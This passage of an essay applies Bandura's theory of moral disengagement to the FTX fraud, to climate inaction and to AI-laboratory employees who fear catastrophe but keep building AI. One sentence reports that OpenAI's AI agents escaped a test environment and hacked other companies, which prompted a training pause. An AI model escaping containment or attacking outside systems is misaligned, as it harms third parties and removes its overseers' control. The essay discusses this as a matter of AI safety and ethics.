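Mackenzie (2024) explains FTX by the normalisation of deviance combined with a cult of personality. "Normalisation of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. NASA kept launching with damaged rocket seals because earlier flights had come back safely, until the damage looked routine. People in such an organization don't need to excuse what they do, because they no longer see anything wrong with it.

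This could explain how FTX's staff got used to customers' deposits arriving in accounts that Alameda controlled. It explains the false balance sheets much less well, because people who see nothing wrong with a practice have little reason to hide it. By 2022, at least, some insiders knew that lenders and customers would object.

The cult of personality is harder to separate from Bandura's theory. An admirer does what the leader wants because they believe the leader must be right, while someone who displaces responsibility may think the leader is wrong but considers the decision the leader's responsibility. Ellison's testimony contains hints of both, since she described absorbing Bankman-Fried's moral views and also described him as the one who decided.

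Another possibility is moral licensing, in which people behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned the right to. Moral justification differs in that the bad act is meant to serve a good end, as when someone steals to give to charity. A person acting under moral licensing steals because they have already been charitable, and the stolen money need not go to a good cause.

FTX's spending gives some reason to take moral licensing seriously. Can Sun, the company's general counsel, discussed records of $2.17 billion in loans to executives, including one of about $370 million to Bankman-Fried, according to the archive's *Can Sun Testimony & Transcripts*. Loans that large cast some doubt on the idea that everything was for the greater good, although executives could have used them for investments or donations as well as for themselves. But no one at FTX is known to have said that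 past generosity entitled them to customers' money, whereas Ellison did say that utilitarian reasoning affected her. The evidence in her case therefore favors moral justification over licensing. There is little evidence for either in Bankman-Fried's case, and ambition or fear of losing the company would explain his conduct equally well.

### Why environmental harm is easy to live with

FTX's customers found out within days that their money was gone, and they knew whom to blame. Environmental damage is usually much harder to trace to anyone. *Impeding ecological sustainability through selective moral disengagement* (Bandura, 2007) argues that this difficulty makes it unusually easy for people to disengage morally from the damage. Bandura returns to the subject in the last chapter of his 2016 book.

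When a commuter drives to work, the exhaust mixes with everyone else's, stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and adds slightly to heat or drought in places the driver will never see. The drive doesn't feel harmful, so it prompts little guilt. Delay and distance make it easier for the driver to play down the consequences. With so many other drivers, each person's share is tiny, which makes diffusion of responsibility easy. Bandura adds that because such outcomes have many causes, there is always something to dispute, and people can demand complete certainty before they change anything.

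He borrows from Beck a sequence of arguments against acting on climate change. In this sequence, people first say that the climate isn't changing. Then they accept that it may be warming but call the cause unknown and the forecasts unreliable. Next they call the change small or even pleasant, and finally they say that nothing can be done, or that doing it would ruin the economy. Any of these could be an honest opinion. It would be more suspicious if the same person moved through all of them as the evidence came in, because their reasons would keep changing while their conclusion didn't. But a list of arguments doesn't establish that anyone has done this.

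Bandura finds other mechanisms in the dispute over the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required developed countries to cut their emissions and exempted developing ones. The United States called the exemption unfair because China and India were growing fast. Developing countries answered that rich countries had caused the problem. Bandura writes that both sides could feel righteous about their own pollution by comparing themselves with each other.

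But both sides also had a point, and this is a general difficulty with the environmental cases. One driver's emissions do make almost no difference, and rich countries had emitted more. An accurate statement can still serve as an excuse, so an observer can't identify disengagement by checking whether the statement is true. It would be more informative to check whether people apply the argument evenly, for instance whether someone who says a single car doesn't matter also thinks a single vote or small theft doesn't.

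Bandura sometimes treats disagreement as moral disengagement. He regards population growth as the root cause of environmental damage and describes environmental groups that dropped the subject as evading a moral issue. Greenpeace had said that population "is not an issue for us". But the same article reports that the richest industrialized countries produce about two-thirds of greenhouse gases and Africa about 3%, which is a reasonable basis for worrying more about consumption than population. Bandura also warned that India would reach two billion people in 44 years if its fertility rate stayed the same, but that rate has since fallen to about two children per woman. Some of these groups may well have been afraid of offending donors, as he says, but others may just have weighed the evidence differently.

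### Two Australian surveys

Leviston and Walker, in *The Influence of Moral Disengagement on Responses to Climate Change*, looked for disengagement among the general public. In July 2010 and July 2011 they ran nationally representative online surveys of just over 5,000 Australians each, and 1,355 people answered both. Respondents rated how strongly they felt a moral duty to do something about climate change and an ethical responsibility to change their own behaviour. The researchers averaged the two ratings and counted a low score as disengagement.

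People who felt a stronger sense of duty did more for the environment, on an index of 16 behaviours such as switching off lights and taking public transport (a correlation of .58). They also felt guiltier about climate change (.51). Those who thought humans were largely causing climate change averaged 3.89 out of 5 on duty, compared with 2.17 for those who thought it wasn't happening.

A low score is doubtful evidence of disengagement, because someone who doesn't believe in climate change will see no duty to fight it. Bandura's own questionnaire at least includes questions about excuses. The duty score also correlated .84 with the belief that individuals can make a difference. Two-question measures are so imprecise that this is about as high as such a correlation can get, so the two are barely distinguishable in this survey.

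Whatever they believed about the cause of climate change, people held governments, corporations and other large bodies more responsible than "normal individuals". Leviston and Walker interpret this as diffusion of responsibility. But if people were using governments to excuse themselves, those who held governments most responsible should have felt the least personal duty, and they felt more. Personal duty correlated positively with the responsibility given to every group on the list, from .43 for big polluting countries to .59 for local governments. Perhaps people who take climate change seriously expect more of everybody.

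Because some people answered twice, the researchers could also look at change over time. The 134 people who stopped believing that humans were the main cause felt less duty a year later. The 92 who moved the other way showed no significant rise in duty. Greater duty in 2010 predicted more guilt in 2011 (.21), but guilt in 2010 also predicted later duty (.16), and the difference between the two effects was barely significant. The effect of duty on later guilt fits the idea that disengagement reduces guilt, but the reverse effect suggests that feeling guilty keeps people engaged. The surveys also can't establish whether anyone became a sceptic in order to feel better.

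### Deceiving the public and excusing oneself

When a company says that the science is unsettled, it may be lying to its customers, or its managers may believe the claim and feel less guilty as a result. Case studies often classify both as moral disengagement, even though people who excuse themselves must find the excuse at least half convincing, which a liar does not.

Bandura's account of front organizations conflates hiding responsibility from the public with hiding it from oneself. Real estate, oil and gas companies formed a "National Wetlands Coalition" to open up wetlands for development, and a fishing industry group called itself the "Sea Lion Defense Fund" while fighting limits on catching the sea lions' food. Bandura classes this as displacement of responsibility. But whoever chose those names presumably knew what the organizations were for. The names hid responsibility from the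 public, but there is no sign that they hid it from the organizations' funders.

Internal documents can help show whether managers believe their own public denials, because people write them for a different audience. If managers admit a danger in private and deny it in public, they are deceiving people. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the famous line "doubt is our product". Its author was planning how to influence smokers, and gave no sign of needing the doubt to ease his own conscience.

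Other tobacco documents look more like self-exoneration. Bandura cites an analysis by White and colleagues in which industry employees appear as embattled defenders of human rights, protecting smokers from health zealots who want to take away their pleasures. If employees wrote this to one another, with no customers or regulators to persuade, they may well have believed it. But people also write memos to impress their superiors, and a cautious company may expect a court to read them.

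Someone who lies to the public may also need an excuse for lying, because most people consider it wrong. Ellison's false balance sheets deceived lenders, and the argument about the greater good, if she believed it, helped her to send them. A lie can also give other people an excuse. A tobacco farmer who believes that the link between smoking and cancer is unproven may have got that belief from a company that knew it was false.

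Bankman-Fried's request to Sun is mainly an example of deception rather than moral disengagement. On 7 November 2022, with FTX $7 billion short of what it needed for withdrawals, he asked Sun, a lawyer, to identify possible legal justifications for the missing money. Sun considered whether the money might have come from dormant accounts, whether customers had agreed to lend it, and whether its ownership was uncertain. None of these fitted the facts as Sun understood them, and he resigned the next day. A justification sought after the money was gone can't have made it easier to take, and a client who asks a lawyer for a defence usually wants something to tell other people.

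### What a case study can establish

In the FTX case, a participant in a large fraud said that an argument about the greater good had loosened her moral views. Correlations between questionnaire scores cannot provide this kind of evidence. A detailed case can also rule out explanations. The balance sheets and Singh's evidence make it hard to argue that nobody involved noticed a problem.

It is much harder to show that the excuse affected Ellison's conduct. She might have sent the balance sheets anyway, out of loyalty or fear, and we can't observe what she would have done under an employer who didn't make utilitarian arguments. Many people accept such arguments and never steal, and many fraudsters have acted without them. The famous cases may also make the connection look stronger than it is, because people rarely write case studies of firms where a founder talked about the greater good and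 the accounts were in order.

Bandura's eight mechanisms also cover most of what a wrongdoer could say in their own defence, so finding one of them in a transcript is a weak test of the theory. People who say they knew an act was wrong, had no excuse and did it anyway would challenge the theory more. Singh came close to saying this about the altered revenue.

Better evidence would come from what people wrote before they acted, and from comparing colleagues who faced the same decision. Sun is only a partial comparison. He had relied on what management told him without checking the accounts himself, and he left when he learned the facts, whereas Ellison and Singh stayed after learning them. To find out whether excuses explain the difference, we would need to know what each of them was thinking in the summer of 2022, but most public evidence comes from court proceedings more than a year later.

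## The argument over employees of AI laboratories

Employees of AI laboratories are giving their reasons for doing their work before anyone knows how it will turn out, whereas most public evidence about how FTX's staff justified themselves dates from after the collapse. Some of these employees say their work could end in catastrophe, for instance if people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Critics accuse them of making excuses for work they should refuse to do.

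It is easy to confirm that people with such fears help to build AI, but much harder to show that excuses keep them in their jobs. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the risk that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the comments that 70 early signatories had made public. One signatory, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, feels "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. A Google employee worries that the company is contributing to a race that makes catastrophe "much more likely".

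### Who makes the charge

Some critics cite Bandura, including Hagendorff (2020), who argued in *AI virtues* that ethical guidelines do little to change how people in AI behave because the guidelines ignore psychological forces such as moral disengagement, conformity and time pressure. He summarized most of Bandura's mechanisms but gave no example of anyone in AI using them. He also included changing one's definition of what is ethical, which isn't moral disengagement in Bandura's sense because the person no longer holds the old standard.

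The programmer Greg Wilson (2026), in *The Psychology of Building Harmful Things*, calls the phrase "we just build hammers" the most common form of moral disengagement in technology work. Engineers who use it present themselves as neutral suppliers and assign all responsibility to the tool's users. Wilson replies that a system designed to hold teenagers' attention is not neutral in the way a hammer is, because programmers chose what it should maximize and their bosses approved the choice.

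Wilson's main example is Facebook, but the hammer excuse is less useful to the AI employees with the gravest fears. It might comfort someone who worries only about criminals misusing a model, but employees who fear that an AI system will act against everyone's wishes can't put all the responsibility on its users.

In online forums about AI risk, critics describe similar processes without citing Bandura. One commenter expects laboratory employees to follow instructions because they defer to authority, see colleagues doing the same, get used to things gradually getting worse and have already committed so much. Deference resembles displacement of responsibility, and the example of colleagues may encourage diffusion of responsibility. Other critics blame high salaries. Money gives people a motive to look for an excuse, but someone who takes it while fully aware of doing wrong isn't morally disengaged.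 These critics mostly apply general psychology to the laboratories, which is a reasonable basis for suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

### What people who work in AI tell interviewers

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found participants through AI events on LinkedIn. Most were managers, data scientists, engineers and researchers in ordinary businesses, and few worked at leading laboratories.

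Many participants struggled to say who was responsible for harms such as biased decisions, and most often blamed the data. A salesperson said that people build these systems in so many layers that nobody has "full accountability or understanding of the whole process". When discussing trade-offs such as fairness against accuracy, participants consistently said that other people and institutions should make the choice. An AI policy specialist described his role as setting out options for somebody else to choose from.

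These answers sound like displacement and diffusion of responsibility, but they may also be accurate. A salesperson doesn't control the training data, and a policy adviser may have no authority to decide. Some participants rejected such excuses. One developer said that he and his peers "can't blindly close our eyes" and blame bad data. Another participant blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions, although his company stood to get the work.

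One man said he will "switch off completely" when he hears words like "catastrophic". This resembles the arms dealer Frank Terpil's remark about blanking off the consequences of his business. But Terpil said that thinking about them would have stopped him, whereas this man may just find talk of catastrophe unconvincing.

Anthis and colleagues studied how people make sense of AI and did not measure moral disengagement. To measure it among laboratory staff, a researcher would need to find out whether the staff hold a standard that condemns their work, and which excuses they accept. The researcher could ask how dangerous they think the work is, and whether they would condemn someone at a rival company for doing the same job.

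An older and much smaller study illustrates why a gap between values and practice is not enough to show moral disengagement. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six people at five companies. All six said that considering ethics was useful but that their AI development did not take it into account. They may have been excusing themselves, but Vakkuri and colleagues point to a simpler explanation, that the companies had no clear methods for considering ethics and people disagreed about what "ethics" meant. A respondent who worked on medical software said that strict regulation made the team think about ethics less, because the rules already covered it.

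### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

People who fear AI and still build it need a stronger defence than blaming the data. They usually argue that someone less careful would otherwise build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety.

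The argument could involve several of Bandura's mechanisms at once. It offers a moral justification, because building the dangerous technology becomes a way of protecting people from it, and an advantageous comparison with a less careful rival. An employee who thinks the technology is coming anyway can also minimize the consequences of their own work, or blame competition for leaving them no choice. The employee might then feel proud of the work as well as free of guilt, as Bandura observed of moral justification in general.

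Yet it is also an argument about facts, and it could be correct. It depends on several claims, each of which evidence could undermine.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Somebody else would build a comparable system about as soon | Rivals are far behind, or governments can enforce a limit |
| That rival would be less careful | The rival's safeguards and safety record are as good |
| The careful company will stay careful under competition | It drops safeguards in order to keep up |
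| Its extra care outweighs any speeding up of the race | Rivals rush to match each model it releases |
| An employee who left would make things worse | An equally careful person would take the job |

A company can be right that it is more careful than its rival and still make the world more dangerous by competing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful company's has a 10% chance. Suppose also that only the first system built matters, and that the careful company has a 30% chance of building it. By competing, the careful company lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and hurrying adds five percentage points, the risk rises to 22%.

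Employees of every laboratory can also tell themselves that the other laboratories are less careful, but at most one laboratory can be the most careful. Hagendorff notes that people tend to rate their own organization as more ethical than others. So many employees who rely on this argument are probably mistaken about their employer, even if they are sincere.

Individual employees also need to apply the replacement argument equally to leaving and staying. An engineer might say that leaving would change nothing because the company would hire a replacement, and also that staying matters because they are unusually careful. Both can be true if the replacement would be just as skilled but less careful. But an engineer who is easy to replace in every respect can't claim much credit for staying.

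### The case for the employees

Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". Part of his answer is that the probability of disaster from AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. For example, whether someone can use a model to help make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. If that is right, an exodus of cautious people could increase the danger.

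Safety researchers have additional reasons to work inside a laboratory. They can study models that outsiders cannot see, talk every day to the people who build them, put objections on record, and alert the public if the company behaves recklessly. Critics answer that safety teams help a company look responsible and attract idealistic recruits. They also ask when, if ever, these insiders would resist. Wilson's account of Facebook gives this worry some support. Researchers there documented harms and recommended changes, but the company carried on and most of the researchers stayed. But the public knows about those harms because an employee, Frances Haugen, left with the documents.

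In a forum exchange, someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable objected to critics who call laboratory staff evil. The employee said that staff range from ordinary people with a vague story about doing good to deeply principled people trying to improve the world, and that most aren't knowingly doing wrong because they don't expect their work to do the harm that critics expect. The employee thought their own work reduced the risk of human extinction on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that it was an immensely harmful mistake.

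Someone who had stopped thinking about the consequences would be unlikely to volunteer that figure. Volunteering it doesn't settle whether they should take the risk, particularly since most of the people who would be harmed have not agreed to it. But a person can decide wrongly without being morally disengaged.

Others in the exchange replied that ignorance is a weak defence for someone who never looked into the risks. The employee largely agreed, and thought it reasonable to accuse many laboratory workers of negligence or wilful ignorance. This version of the charge best fits Bandura's theory, in which people protect themselves by not asking questions whose answers they suspect. It also requires evidence about each person, because some employees have clearly studied the risks at length.

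### Telling a reason from an excuse

Two engineers at an AI laboratory might both say that if they didn't build the technology, someone less careful would. One has compared the rivals' safety records and decided what would change their mind. The other enjoys the job and picked up the claim from colleagues. The second engineer's motives don't affect whether the claim is true. If it is true, both engineers may be right to stay, and if it is false, the first is wrong despite thinking carefully. Critics therefore have to show that the argument fails before they explain why people believe it.

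To judge whether an employee is making an excuse, it helps to know if they said in advance what would make them leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, he left, though most of his colleagues stayed. His departure showed that the danger from a rival really was his reason for taking part. Hagendorff adds that people feel strongly obliged to keep commitments they make in public. But an employee can choose a condition so extreme that it will never be met, or revise it once it is met.

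Personal sacrifice is another good sign, since an employee who gives up a promotion to oppose a risky release probably cares about the risk. It is weaker evidence that the cause is right, because Bandura's theory also covers fighters who risk their lives for causes he considers monstrous. Staying in a well-paid job does not prove that an employee's argument for staying is an excuse, since the argument would be the same if the job paid badly.

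Another check is whether an employee's mistakes about risk tend to favor the employer. Honest errors should sometimes do so and sometimes not. If an employee takes every new finding, reassuring or alarming, as a reason to continue, the conclusion probably doesn't depend on the findings. Forum critics similarly complain that errors in some safety research done inside companies tend to favor the company. Few outsiders can check for this pattern in a person's judgments, because they would need to follow them for years.

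### The letter and the slowdown

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

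A defender can point out that the signatories described the danger publicly and asked for tools that could restrain their own employers. People who were minimizing the consequences of their work would be unlikely to do that. Those who sincerely make the "someone less careful" argument would probably also want such tools, because an enforceable agreement would remove the reason to race.

A critic can reply that signing did not change the signatories' daily work. They blamed competition for the problem and left the solution to governments, and with more than a thousand names on the letter, no individual signatory had to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superhuman AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He said that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at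 once.

Many employees probably risked little by signing. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and gives estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first day, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or may have found it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive had signed. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, so some of them may have expected repercussions.

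In September, Amodei went further and wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine but still objected to letting the industry regulate itself. This objection is stronger than an attack on Amodei's motives because it holds even if he is sincere.

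Amodei's November essay proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also lists a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Companies have accepted some delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei had disclosed one at Anthropic. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. A company that pauses loses time in a race, so a pause is better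 evidence of concern than an essay. But OpenAI paused after a serious failure had already become public, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company.

Critics can still object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. In February, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics can say it failed the test of advance commitments, because it abandoned them before it had to keep them.

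Anthropic's defenders can answer that stopping alone achieves little if less careful rivals carry on. That may be true, but the "someone less careful" argument, which justifies joining the race because the company is careful, can then justify giving up any precaution that slows the company down. Employees who rely on it therefore need to know which precautions they would refuse to give up.

### Critics can make excuses too

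Some forum critics want people to shame and ostracize laboratory employees, and call them evil or traitors to humanity. Bandura's mechanisms can apply to these critics too. If human survival is at stake, cruelty to an engineer can look like a duty, and it seems trivial compared with extinction. When one commenter brought up Adolf Eichmann, an organizer of the Holocaust, an OpenAI researcher objected to the comparison and said it made them less willing to talk to people with such views.

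Calling someone evil is better described as moral justification than as dehumanization. One of the harshest critics wants employees to feel intense shame and then have a chance to redeem themselves by exposing their employers, which treats them as people with a conscience. The critic's justification might be sound, and so might an employee's. Other critics regard the work as an atrocity but prefer to condemn the work rather than the person, partly because they worry about losing basic decency toward people they could be wrong about. They are also more likely to learn why a particular employee stays, since people seldom explain their doubts to someone who has called them evil.
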